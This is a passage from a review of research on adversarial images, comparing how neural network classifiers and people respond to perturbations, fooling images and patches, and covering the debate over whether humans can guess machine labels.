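A more basic problem is that Salvatore and colleagues compare networks and people by different standards. They count any image that a network labels "cat", including images that no camera would produce, but for people they count only photographs of cats. People also recognize cats in drawings, behind dirty windows and on badly tuned televisions.

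In the strict mathematical sense, the human category has all 3,072 dimensions, because people will still see a cat if any combination of the 3,072 values in a cat photograph changes by one level. The study's measures are less sensitive than that, but noise also raises them. If a collection of photographs has a participation ratio of 10, adding independent noise with the same total variance as the photographs raises the ratio to about 40. Adding four times as much raises it to about 230, close to the value for the most robust networks. Noise that heavy might hide a cat in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. People would tolerate more noise in a larger picture, where they can average over neighbouring pixels, but finding out how much more would require measurement.

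Tolerance to change generally makes a category larger. A classifier that ignores a kind of change accepts every version of an image that differs only in that way, which adds dimensions to the class. If human vision is robust because it ignores many changes, then the human category of cats should be very large too, although it would spread around pictures of cats rather than through static.

The ratio of 3,060 to 10 does not measure how much larger the network's "cat" category is than the human one, because the two figures come from different kinds of image. Among photographs, a good network and people label nearly the same ones "cat", and both sets have a dimension of about 10. Nobody has yet measured the dimension of the human category among all possible images. The samples do show that standard networks confidently label static as "cat" when people see no cat in it, but Nguyen and colleagues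 had already shown this with their fooling images.

The geometric account predicts that a perturbation against a standard network need not contain anything cat-like. It only has to move the image across a nearby boundary, so people should be unable to decipher it or be swayed by it. As the dimension of a class falls towards that of photographs, an image should have to look more like a cat before the network classifies it as one, and the perturbations should become easier to recognise.

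Salvatore and colleagues present this as a rival to Ilyas and colleagues' theory, which they say cannot explain why robust models have lower-dimensional classes overall. But the geometric account describes where a network's boundaries lie without explaining why training put them there. Possible reasons include brittle patterns in the data and accidents of training like those in Nakkiran's experiments. It also does not explain the relabelled-image result, since training on images pushed across one network's nearest boundary should not teach another network to recognise real cats.

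## Whether people notice the perturbations and are swayed by them

Ilyas and colleagues assume that people ignore the changes an attack makes to an image. The explanations based on superposition and on the geometry of classes predict that a perturbation against a standard network will mean little to a person. Nearly all the experiments behind these claims about people tested only networks. Other researchers have since tested whether people notice the perturbations and whether these shift their answers towards the machine's label.

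### Spotting an altered photograph

Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people online to judge photographs of birds. Each participant first saw a clean photograph beside one perturbed with ε = 8, and then a second pair with ε = 1, which showed that some changes would be hard to see. Participants then judged whether each of 50 images was perturbed. These were ten photographs, each shown clean and with perturbations of ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8.

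People almost always missed the perturbation at ε = 1 and did poorly at ε = 2. They spotted it in most images at ε = 4 and in over 80% at ε = 8. False alarms can't explain the high rate at ε = 8, because anyone who often called clean images perturbed would have called the ε = 1 images perturbed too, since they look nearly identical to clean ones.

In the same study, an attack with ε = 1 cut the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on bird photographs from 73.7% to 0.15%, even though the altered images look untouched to people. At ε = 8, a limit that many studies use, most people can see the perturbation if they look for it. Redgrave and Czajka doubt that attacks this easy to notice should count as truly successful.

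The survey probably made detection easier than it would be in daily life, since participants knew what to look for and saw every photograph five times. But they weren't asked to compare two versions directly. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) describes a test in which fifty people had up to ten seconds to say whether two images were identical. Half of the pairs were. With small perturbations, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These perturbations targeted neurons in the visual cortex, so the result may not apply exactly to perturbations that target a classifier.

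Attacks with the same perturbation limit also differ in how much they change the image. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compares five attacks at ε = 16, and their average change to a pixel value ranges from about 8 to 15 levels, so some are probably easier to notice than others.

### Perturbations that change the picture

The theory of Ilyas and colleagues allows people to notice a perturbation, as long as they still give the image the same label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that attacks on small images can change people's labels. They had trained a robust model that withstood attacks with ε = 8 on 73.71% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the team then labelled the attacked versions of the other 2,629 images, rated their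 confidence as high or low, and afterwards labelled the clean versions. GPT-4 labelled the attacked images as a fourth judge.

The three people were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would get 90.5% of the whole attacked test set right, assuming they make no mistakes on the 7,371 images the model got right. This means the three were right on about 64% of the images that fooled the model.

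Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid, meaning that they no longer fit their original label. An image counted as invalid if at most one of the four judges gave the correct label and no person gave it with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images (about 280), most of the people made the same mistake as the model. The attack had turned these into recognisable pictures of something else, while the rest showed no clear object.

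Three people from the research team are a small and unusual sample, and some of the images were hard to label before the attack. CIFAR-10 pictures are also only 32 pixels wide, so they contain little detail to outweigh a change of 8 levels. The attacks were on a robust model, and such attacks affect people more strongly than attacks on standard models do. The study therefore doesn't show that people would mislabel larger photographs perturbed against an ordinary network. It does show that perturbations within a budget of 8 can change the meaning of a CIFAR-10 picture, since about 7% of the test set became invalid. Robust accuracy counts a model's answer on these pictures as an error even when people agree with it. Without them, the same model's robust accuracy rises to 79.5%.

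### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations can sway people when the picture's class stays the same. People hardly ever mistake a clear photograph of a cat for a dog, so a slight influence would not show up in their answers. The researchers therefore made the task hard enough that people made mistakes on clean photographs too. They showed each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. Participants then pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". Thirty-eight people completed between 140 and 950 trials each.

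Elsayed and colleagues computed the perturbations on ten networks at once, because an attack that fools many networks is more likely to fool another one, and perhaps a person. The eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so fine detail added at the edge of the picture could not affect anyone. To limit the attack to detail that people can see, the researchers put a simulated retina in front of the networks. This layer blurs the image increasingly towards its edges, following measurements of the macaque visual system. The perturbation budget was 32, which was large enough for people to notice on the screen but, in their judgement, did not change what the picture showed.

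Any noise makes a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so as a control Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to its photograph, which keeps the amount of noise the same. On two networks that were not used to create the perturbations, the original versions succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the networks' answers.

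People were less accurate with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). The table shows how many participants were less accurate on the adversarial images than on each kind of comparison image.

| Choice | Participants | Lower than with flipped perturbations | Lower than on clean photographs |
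|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 22 | 29 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 16 | 19 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 23 | 21 |

Veerabadran and colleagues report that the original perturbations raised the error rate by between 4 and 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) compared with the flipped ones. The average difference was about two thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.66). This is Experiment 1 of their 2023 paper, but they say that it first appeared in the 2018 paper, and the participant numbers are the same, so it is not a replication. The 91 results in the table come from only 38 people, many of whom made more than one of the three choices.

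### Two wrong answers, and pictures with hidden parts

People might make more errors just because the perturbation makes the cat harder to recognise, not because they see a hint of a dog. "Dog" is the only other answer they can give. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues included trials on which both answers were wrong. For example, a participant sorting cats from dogs might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". The perturbation budget was slightly larger on these trials, at 40. If the perturbation only made images harder to recognise, people should have chosen its target class half of the time. They chose it significantly more often than that in all three groups, most of all with spiders and snakes.

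The perturbation biased which wrong answer people chose when they responded quickly, but the bias was not statistically significant in their slowest responses. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people answered faster when the perturbation had given them a more definite impression.

These trials also help with an objection that the flipped control doesn't answer, which is that the original perturbation may cause more errors than the flipped one simply because it hides more important parts of the picture. An attack on a picture of a cat may concentrate on the ears and muzzle, which distinguish cats from dogs, while the same perturbation turned upside down may fall on the paws or the carpet. But hiding parts of an aeroplane, as in these trials, gives people no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat".

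Veerabadran and colleagues tested the objection by repeating the cat and dog task with 50 people recruited online and no time limit. Participants made errors on 13.5% of images with the original perturbations and 8.9% of images with flipped ones. Unlimited time should make a faint hint of a dog matter less, because people can see the cat clearly, but it doesn't help them see a muzzle that the perturbation has hidden. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that hidden regions may explain part of the 2018 result.

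The new figures also raise doubt about whether the effect depends on limited viewing time. Elsayed and colleagues had concluded that their images fool people only when time is limited, and suggested that the brain's feedback connections, which need time to act, may protect people from adversarial images. But the gap of 4.6 points with unlimited time is within the range they had measured with brief viewing. The comparison is imprecise, because the two groups of participants differed and only one pair of animals was tested both ways, but it gives no sign that extra time removes the effect.

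The trials with two wrong answers also have a weakness, because a perturbation with ε = 40 is easy to see. Some participants may have recognised something in it, such as a patch of fur, and used it to choose between two answers they knew were wrong. Elsayed and colleagues describe visible changes of this kind. Their attacks disrupted some edges, sharpened others, altered textures and used dark areas, where a change of a given size is more visible.

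### Comparing two versions of one photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues avoided both brief viewing and large perturbations in their Experiments 2 to 4. They showed participants two altered versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they wanted, with an ε of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Participants had to choose the version that looked more like a given class, answering questions such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both versions had the same main content, so participants could not use it to choose between them.

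They computed the perturbations on six networks. Because participants used their own computers at home, the attack also had to keep working when the image was rotated, shifted or resized, to simulate different screens and viewing positions. Each participant made 104 choices, eight of which had an obvious answer. Anyone who got one of those eight wrong (or two in Experiment 4) was excluded.

The measure of bias is

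bias = (choices of the version perturbed towards the class in the question) / (all choices) − 0.5.

A bias of 0 means people chose at random or their preferences cancelled out, and a bias of 0.5 would mean they always chose the model's answer. The table gives the share of choices that matched the model's answer, before subtracting 0.5, averaged over the four budgets.

| Experiment | The two versions | Participants | Choices in the model's direction (95% interval) |
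|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat photograph made more cat-like to the networks, and the same photograph made less cat-like | 389 | 53–55% |
| 3 | A photograph of something else perturbed towards "cat", and the same photograph with that perturbation flipped left to right | 396 | 55–57% |
| 4 | A photograph of something else perturbed towards "cat", and the same photograph perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 55–57% |

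Each experiment used four classes or pairs of classes, and the bias was reliably above zero for all of them. The bias grew with the perturbation budget and was significant in all three experiments even at ε = 2.

Experiment 2 used the most natural question, but an attack could make a cat more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. Experiment 3 rules this out by using the same perturbation in both versions, flipped in one of them. But the version with the unflipped perturbation looked more distorted, and people might associate distortion with an unusual answer. Veerabadran and colleagues ran a further control and found that this did not explain the choices.

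In Experiment 4, people saw the same two versions of an image with both questions, which was more cat-like and which was more truck-like. Those who chose one version as more cat-like tended to choose the other as more truck-like. A general preference for the sharper, stranger or more distorted picture would have led to the same choice for both questions, so this experiment is the best evidence that the perturbations contain information about their target class that people can use. Its drawback is that the question is odd when neither picture looks like the target class, as when people must choose the more cat-like of two pictures of an omelette.

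### What a forced choice can reveal

*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), an article on the study by two of its researchers, reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. This fits the idea that a cue can influence people who can't name it. But it also means that the bias depends on the form of the question, since someone free to answer "neither" would presumably have done so. The experiments show that the perturbation can sway a choice when the participant has nothing else to go on, but not that it changes what object the participant sees in the image.

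At the larger budgets, people may have noticed the perturbation and worked out an answer from it. Redgrave and Czajka's participants spotted most perturbations at ε = 4 and above, and a person who sees something like a whisker in the sky can use it to answer a question about cats. The participants also knew that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's, so some may have tried to guess the machine's answer.

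Veerabadran and colleagues looked for signs that people noticed the perturbations and were swayed by them. They used a standard measure of image similarity to estimate how conspicuous each perturbation was, and found no credible evidence that the more conspicuous ones had more influence. This is only indirect evidence, because such measures don't capture everything that people notice.

The results at ε = 2 are harder to explain as educated guesses, because people rarely spot perturbations of that size when they see one image at a time. But the difference could be easier to find with both versions on the screen, and nobody asked these participants whether they could see it. So it seems likely, but not certain, that some perturbations sway people who haven't noticed them.

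Participants made few errors when they had to name the class of a single image, even at ε = 16. The perturbations biased their choices between two versions of an omelette image but did not stop them from recognising an omelette, so they did not rely on the cue to identify the object.

### How small the effect is

At ε = 2, people in Experiment 4 chose the model's answer 52% of the time. Veerabadran and colleagues gave the same choices to a network that had not been used to compute the perturbations, and it chose the model's answer 85.3% of the time. One way to compare these figures is to suppose that the cue decides a certain share q of the choices and that the rest are coin tosses. Then

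share in the model's direction = q + (1 − q)/2, so q = 2 × share − 1.

On this simple model, the perturbation determined 4% of people's choices (q = 0.04) and about 71% of the network's (q ≈ 0.71).

The effect is too small to see in any one person. If the 96 ordinary choices were divided equally among the four budgets, each participant made 24 choices at ε = 2. A 52% share is about 12.5 choices in the model's direction, compared with 12 expected by chance, and luck typically moves the total up or down by about 2.4. The bias is detectable only because 389 people together made over 9,000 such choices, enough that luck typically moves the overall share by only about half a percentage point.

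Part of the gap between people and networks comes from inattention rather than vision, since participants who aren't paying attention choose at random and pull the average towards 50%. The attack also had an advantage against the network because it had used six other networks of the same general kind, whereas nobody can compute a perturbation directly on a human visual system. The 52% therefore measures how much these perturbations affected people, not how much the best possible perturbation of the same size could.

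Veerabadran and colleagues think the main reasons are differences between networks and people. Networks learn from still photographs, usually only to classify them. They represent the three-dimensional scene indirectly at best, and most lack the brain's feedback connections. The experiments don't test these explanations against one another.

The networks' responses also partly predicted which images would influence people most. Veerabadran and colleagues compared the human bias for each of 1,536 images with the response of a network that had not been used in the attack. The rank correlation was 0.13 in Experiment 2, 0.29 in Experiment 3 and 0.18 in Experiment 4. These correlations are low, but with only about 25 human choices per image, chance alone would keep them well below 1 even if people and networks were sensitive to exactly the same things. Some of the correlation may also reflect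 the difference between small and large perturbations, because the human bias grows with the budget and the network's response probably does too.

### Which part of the perturbation sways people

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. If these patterns are the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe, then people can perceive such features to some extent. But the experiments don't show that people respond to the same part of the perturbation as the networks do.

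The leak that Engstrom and colleagues described in the relabelled images suggests another explanation. In their example, perturbing a dog towards "cat" moves a robust feature only from −1 to −0.9, and everyone still calls it a dog. But people asked to choose between a picture at −0.9 and one at −1.1 may pick the first as more cat-like slightly more than half the time. Comparing two nearly identical pictures is a good way to detect such a small shift. People could therefore be responding to small changes in ordinary, visible features, while the network's much stronger response comes mostly from features that people don't perceive.

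This explanation would fit a bias that is small, grows with the perturbation budget and leaves the label of a single picture unchanged. It also would not contradict the theory of Ilyas and colleagues. To test it, researchers would have to separate the robust and non-robust parts of a perturbation and show people each part alone.

Both research groups attacked several networks at once, and Elsayed and colleagues kept an image for the main comparison only if it fooled all ten. This excludes adversarial bugs like those Nakkiran produced, which fool only one network. The experiments therefore show how people respond to perturbations that fool many networks, and an attack on a single network might affect people less. In an informal illustration from Elsayed and colleagues, a cat perturbed towards "dog" looks less like a dog as the number of attacked networks falls from ten to one.

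They also suspected that the simulated retina was important. Veerabadran and colleagues used one too, but could not detect a reliably strong increase in human bias when they added it.

### The evidence for shape

Veerabadran and colleagues then compared two kinds of network to find out what makes a perturbation effective on people. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the image and combines the results into larger patterns. A self-attention network divides the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other from the start. Earlier studies had found that self-attention networks, like people, depend more on shape and less on texture. The two networks were trained on the same data and had similar accuracy on ImageNet, 86.3% and 86.6%.

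In a version of Experiment 4, perturbations from both kinds of network swayed people. Participants chose the model's answer 51.5% of the time when the perturbations came from convolutional networks and 52.5% when they came from self-attention networks. The difference between the two kinds of network was not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

Experiment 5 compared perturbations from the convolutional networks with those from the self-attention networks. Each of the 396 participants saw two versions of a photograph, one with each kind of perturbation, both perturbed towards the same class with ε = 16. When asked which version looked more like the target class, people chose the self-attention version between 60% and 63% of the time (95% interval). The standardised effect size was 0.91, compared with about 0.2 for the bias at ε = 2 in the earlier experiments.

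Three further measurements suggest that shape plays a role. On a set of images designed to separate shape from texture, the self-attention networks had a shape bias of 46.9%, compared with 41.7% for the convolutional ones. Veerabadran and colleagues also smoothed away the fine noise in the perturbations, counted the edges with an edge detector, and found more edges in those from the self-attention networks. People tended to prefer the version whose perturbation had more edges, but the correlation was only 0.16, so edges account for a small part of the preference.

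These results show that people respond to edges in a perturbation, but they don't show that the edges look like parts of the target class. In Experiment 5, both versions were perturbed towards "cat" and the question was always about cats, so someone who chose the picture with the more visible structure would have produced the same result. Veerabadran and colleagues ruled out differences in brightness and contrast, but a picture can have more visible structure without differing in either. The size of the preference adds to this doubt, because it is much larger than the bias of 1.5 to 2.5 points that either kind of network produced in the version of Experiment 4 where people had to tell one target class from another. The larger budget in Experiment 5 may account for some of the gap. Asking about an unrelated class, such as "bottle", would help to test this, because if people still preferred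 the self-attention version, its resemblance to a cat could not be the reason.

Contours also matter to networks. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that the part of a perturbation that follows the object's contours fools models far more effectively than the part in the background. The study also averaged the perturbations that different networks produce for the same image. Averaging should largely cancel whatever is peculiar to one network, and what remained contained features that people could easily recognise. People viewed these features apart from the photograph, so the result does not show that anyone perceives them in the attacked image. But it does suggest that a perturbation that looks like static can contain a faint, recognisable pattern, which an attack on several networks at once would tend to preserve.

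## Whether people can guess the machine's label

Veerabadran and colleagues showed that faint perturbations can sway people's choices, but did not show that people can match them to the machine's label. Nguyen and colleagues had written that networks confidently label some images that are "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone tested that claim on people in eight experiments.

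### Eight versions of the task

Each experiment had about 200 online participants, except the last, which had 400. In most versions, participants were told that a machine labels pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and had to guess its labels. The first four versions used the same 48 fooling images, which are patterns that the network AlexNet labelled as familiar objects.

In the simplest version, each pattern appeared with the machine's label and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 images. People chose the machine's label 74% of the time. They might have managed this just by matching colours, so Zhou and Firestone next used the machine's second choice as the alternative. They then showed all 48 labels at once, and in a further version did the same but asked "What is this?" without mentioning the machine.

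The remaining experiments used other kinds of image:

- **Static.** People saw eight fooling images that look like television static, along with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins. They picked the static image that fitted the label best.
- **Altered digits.** A network had misread 100 handwritten digits after an attack changed some of their pixels. People said which digit they would have picked if they could not give their first impression.
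- **Corner patches.** A small visible patch in the corner of a photograph had made a network label a daisy "jaguar" or an underground train "milk can". People chose between the machine's label and a random one, with example photographs of both.
- **3D objects.** A computer-generated object, such as an orange, had a surface texture that made a network call it something else, such as a power drill. People saw it from three angles and made the same kind of choice.

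Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants and images scored above chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers later calculated the average agreement from the same data, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020).

| Version | Participants above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, one random alternative | 98% | 94% | 74.2% | 50% |
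| Patterns, machine's second choice | 91% | 71% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 79% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 81% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight images | 81% | 100% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 89% | 73% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Corner patches, one random alternative | 87% | 100% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects, one random alternative | 83% | 78% | 59.6% | 50% |

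### Above chance, and by how much

With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants scored above chance, but the average participant agreed with the machine on fewer than five of the 48 images. Random guessing produces one match on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of participants would count as above chance by this method if they all guessed at random. About 26% would get at least two matches, and the rest would come from half of the 37% with exactly one. None of the 335 participants in the two versions with 48 labels agreed with the machine on 24 or more images.

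Nearly all participants can also score above chance if they share a slight tendency to pick the machine's label. If each participant had a 60% chance of picking it in each of 48 two-way choices, about nine in ten would score above chance. The actual results were close to this when the other option was the machine's second choice.

Firestone reviewed the critical paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, for *eLife*, and in the published reviews he defends the original measure with an analogy to dieting. If someone calls a diet totally ineffective, it is fair to answer that 95% of dieters lost weight, even if they lost only a little. The average weight change could mislead, because a few people might lose a lot while most gain. He says that he and Zhou only wanted to refute the phrase "totally unrecognizable", and that the averages also refute it because they are all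 above chance.

Dujmović and colleagues reply that Nguyen and colleagues had claimed only that unrecognisable images are possible, and had themselves noticed that some of their images make sense once the label is known. They also object to the 2019 paper's description of the 98% as a sign of "surprisingly universal agreement". The figures support Firestone's modest claim but not this stronger wording, because about 90% of people's answers differed from the machine's when all 48 labels were available.

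Saunders (2019), in *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, counted only participants whose individual scores were too high to attribute to luck. This lowers the share of participants counted from 98% to 81% in the simplest version, and from 91% to 31% when the alternative is the machine's second choice. But the share expected from guessing also falls, from about half to a few per cent at most, as Firestone pointed out when a draft of the critical paper used a similar count.

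For the static images, only 8.4% of participants met Saunders's criterion, which required at least five matches in just eight choices. That is still far more than chance would produce, since only about one guesser in 800 would meet it. Saunders also notes that all eight images stayed on the screen throughout, so people could rule out images they had already used. Agreement did rise over the session, from about 23% on the first choice to 35% on the last. But even on the first choice, when there was nothing to rule out, agreement was well above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

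The altered digits are weaker evidence that people can guess the machine's label. Saunders found that participants answered "8" very often, whatever the machine had answered. This habit can't explain the whole result, because someone who always says "8" scores roughly at chance if the machine's wrong answers are spread evenly over the digits. But participants averaged only five points above chance, so most of their answers had little to do with the machine's.

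### What a correct "bagel" proves

One of the 48 patterns is a round golden blob that AlexNet labelled "bagel". Suppose a participant notices only that it is golden, and that four of the 48 labels, including "bagel", name golden things (the number four is invented). The participant must choose between "bagel" and a label drawn at random from the other 47. In 44 of the 47 cases, the other label names something that isn't golden, so the participant picks "bagel". In the remaining three, the participant guesses and is right half the time. The expected score is therefore (44 + 1.5)/47, or about 97%.

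| Labels shown beside "bagel" | Correct, using colour alone | Correct, guessing |
|---|---|---|
| One at random from the other 47 | 97% | 50% |
| All of the other 47 | 25% | 2% |
| One other golden thing, such as "pretzel" | 50% | 50% |
| Three other golden things | 25% | 25% |

The participant's knowledge is the same in every row, but what a correct answer shows depends on the alternative label. Choosing "bagel" over "pinwheel" shows only that the participant can match a colour, whereas choosing it over "pretzel" requires a cue that distinguishes the two foods, such as the shape of the hole.

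"Pretzel" was AlexNet's second choice for the blob. Zhou and Firestone conclude from the second-choice experiment that people can pick up on "deeper features" of the images than colour. Dujmović and colleagues object that the second choice isn't always a difficult alternative. The machine was usually over 99% confident in its first choice, which left less than 1% for the other 999 labels, and the highest-ranked of these need not be the one people find most tempting. If it looks nothing like the pattern to a person, people may again be able to pick the machine's first choice by colour alone.

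The results with 48 labels suggest that people can often narrow down the options without being able to identify one. An average of 10% is what they would get by reducing the list to ten labels and guessing among those. The images varied a great deal, however. One labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence, and one labelled "computer keyboard" has rows of rectangles. In the plain "What is this?" version, agreement on 21 of the 48 images was not reliably above chance. Firestone objects that people still did better than chance on a majority of the images, and that the task was deliberately hard. In the version where people guessed the machine's answer, its label was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the images, but was the most popular for only a quarter.

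### Choosing harder alternatives

Dujmović and colleagues tested the colour explanation directly. They showed people ten of the 48 patterns, each with the machine's label and three alternatives. One group of 100 saw random alternatives, while another group of 100 saw alternatives that the researchers chose because they shared an obvious feature with the pattern. For a pattern with a bright orange curve that the machine labelled "volcano", the chosen alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

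People chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, and 28.5% of the time when the alternatives were deliberately chosen. Guessing would give 25%. The smaller difference from chance was still statistically significant, but most of the agreement beyond chance had disappeared.

Firestone calls this design almost a form of "double-dipping", because the researchers chose competing labels that they thought suited the picture, then found that other people agreed. If the machine's label were people's fourth favourite out of 1,000, that would be remarkable agreement, yet three well-chosen competitors could beat it every time. Dujmović and colleagues accept this danger, and they don't claim that agreement would be near chance if people could choose from all 1,000 labels. The objection doesn't undermine their narrower conclusion that the visible features of these patterns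 suggest a group of labels to people, while the machine is almost certain of one.

*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) cites the critical paper as an example of how the choice of images and labels can create similarities or differences between people and machines. This applies to both sides of the debate, since random alternative labels make people look more like the machine, and alternatives chosen because they resemble the picture make people look less like it.

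### Choosing other images

The choice of image matters as much. Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm had produced five patterns for each class, and the network was over 99% confident about all the patterns used in this study. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the class. New participants then saw either the most or the least similar patterns and matched each to one of four labels, which were the network's label and three random ones. They agreed with the network far more often than chance on the most similar patterns and less often than chance on the least similar. For example, agreement was 75% for one pattern labelled "tile roof" and about 17% for another.

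Low agreement on the second set is unsurprising, since people had selected its images for looking wrong. Firestone notes that he and Zhou had predicted a mixture of decipherable and undecipherable images, and had simply used the ones Nguyen and colleagues printed. But printed examples may not be typical either. The result does rule out explaining the high scores by saying that the network has learned what tile roofs look like to people. If it had, both patterns should have looked like roofs.

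In another experiment, 198 people chose between ten labels for four kinds of fooling image, so guessing would match the machine's label 10% of the time. People agreed with the machine on about 26% of the images made to fool a network trained on photographs. For images made to fool a network that recognizes handwritten digits, agreement was 13.5% for images with regular patterns and 10.4% for images that looked like static. Even the 13.5% may be partly due to people's preference for answering "0" and "1".

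People most clearly failed to guess the machine's label for static images that Dujmović and colleagues made themselves. They started with random pixels and followed the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was over 99% confident of a class. Participants saw three of these images with five photographs of the target class, and were asked to pick the image that contained the object. They did no better than the one in three expected from guessing, and they identified no single image reliably above chance. Firestone calls this the most interesting experiment in the paper and accepts the result.

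This result contrasts with the 29% in Zhou and Firestone's static experiment. An evolutionary algorithm produced those images, and Zhou and Firestone noticed that many had a small object-like shape near the centre. Gradient-based methods seem to leave no such shape for people to use. The geometric account of Salvatore and colleagues also predicts this for standard networks.

Images that fool many networks can't depend on the quirks of one, so people might be better at guessing their labels. Zhou and Firestone's similar "knowable noise" conjecture holds that if an attack's noise is visible and its images transfer between systems that recognise objects as well as people do, those images will tend to look like their target class to people. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People were again well above chance when the alternative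 labels were random, but slightly below chance when the alternatives were chosen to share visible features.

The conjecture therefore holds if "look like" means a better match than a random label, but not if it means the best match. The experiment's design put the machine's labels at a disadvantage, though, because the first author removed images that plainly depicted their class, and the researchers chose the competing labels after asking 20 people what the pictures looked like. People's answers agreed with one another more than with the networks' labels, so people weren't choosing at random.

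### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses the label experiments in a broader argument about how to compare minds. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. The two can differ. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface. They seem to know that things fall, and drop their toys because they can't yet control their hands well. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

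A person can describe a fooling image as grey bars on a swirling background, but AlexNet has to pick one of its labels. Firestone argues that a fair test should restrict people in the same way, and that their answers then become more like the machine's. Elsayed and colleagues instead gave the machines a human limitation by putting a simulated retina in front of their networks.

Networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels. This weakens the common argument that they must process images in an alien way because they give nonsense patterns the names of objects at all. But the restriction doesn't explain which labels they choose, since people who had to choose from 48 labels usually chose a different one from the network.

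The same caution applies to comparing confidence. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019), in *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, asked people how sure they were of their answers and got ratings far below the network's 99.6%. Firestone would say that the ratings and the network's percentage measure different things. A person can be confident that "crossword puzzle" is the best label available while being certain that the picture isn't a crossword puzzle, and the network's percentage only compares the available labels. Agreement in the same study ranged from 5% to 59% across ten patterns, which is harder to explain by how people express confidence.

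The distinction between performance and competence also raises a problem for the original experiments, because similar performance doesn't prove similar competence. Firestone acknowledges this as the more familiar half of the problem. A participant may choose "bagel" because of the image's colour while the network responds to something else. Saunders separates seeing as a machine does from working out why it made a mistake. For example, a teacher may know why a pupil added ½ and ⅓ and got ⅖ without being tempted to make the same mistake.

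Asking "What is this?" deals with part of this objection, because nobody had to think about a machine. Agreement was almost the same as when people guessed the machine's answer. Saunders suggests that in both versions people may have been naming what the picture resembled. If so, the agreement didn't require special insight into machines, but it doesn't show which features people and machines had in common.

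Failure on a fair test doesn't always prove a lack of competence. Firestone's example of a difference that remains after a fair comparison is a test in which networks could not efficiently learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. But Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs and then on 28,000 examples, and it reached high accuracy on all 23 of the test's problems. The chance-level results with static images show that people could not decipher those images under those conditions, but they don't establish that human and machine vision must work in fundamentally different ways.

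### Faint perturbations and ordinary recognition

Five of Zhou and Firestone's eight experiments used fooling images, and the other three used changes that people can see. All five experiments in the critical paper also used fooling images. No experiment in either paper tested the faint perturbations of photographs, like the panda's, that Ilyas and colleagues set out to explain.

Zhou and Firestone expect people to fail with barely visible perturbations, but they say this may reveal more about the eye than about how people recognise objects, since a network receives exact pixel values and a person doesn't. Dujmović and colleagues think this can't be the main explanation for adversarial images in general. The same algorithm produced two "tile roof" patterns that are both easy to see, yet people could match only one to its label. Other attacks change an object's colour or pose, which anyone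 can notice. Firestone agrees that eyesight doesn't explain the failures with patterned images but still thinks it may explain those with static. When a perturbation is close to the limit of visibility, we can't tell from a failed guess whether people missed the cue or saw it but couldn't interpret it.

A successful guess doesn't show that people use the cue in ordinary recognition. A fooling image contains no object that could compete with the cue, so choosing "bagel" for a golden blob doesn't show which cues the same person would use to recognize a photograph of a bagel. To guess the machine's label for the altered digits, people had to set aside the digit they saw first, and for the images with corner patches, they had to look past the main object. Some of those patches contain what looks like a miniature of the target class. Zhou and Firestone's participants could guess that the machine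 had answered "jaguar" because of something in the corner, while still seeing that the photograph showed a daisy.

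## Patches and stickers that people see and disregard

People still see a daisy after an attacker puts a bright patch in the corner of the photograph. The limits of the eye may explain why people miss a faint perturbation, but they can't explain this. An attacker who uses a patch limits the area of the change instead of its strength, and doesn't try to hide it. A patch made for many scenes can still work after someone has printed it, moved it and photographed it again, while a faint perturbation usually works on a single photograph.

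### Toasters and miniature jaguars

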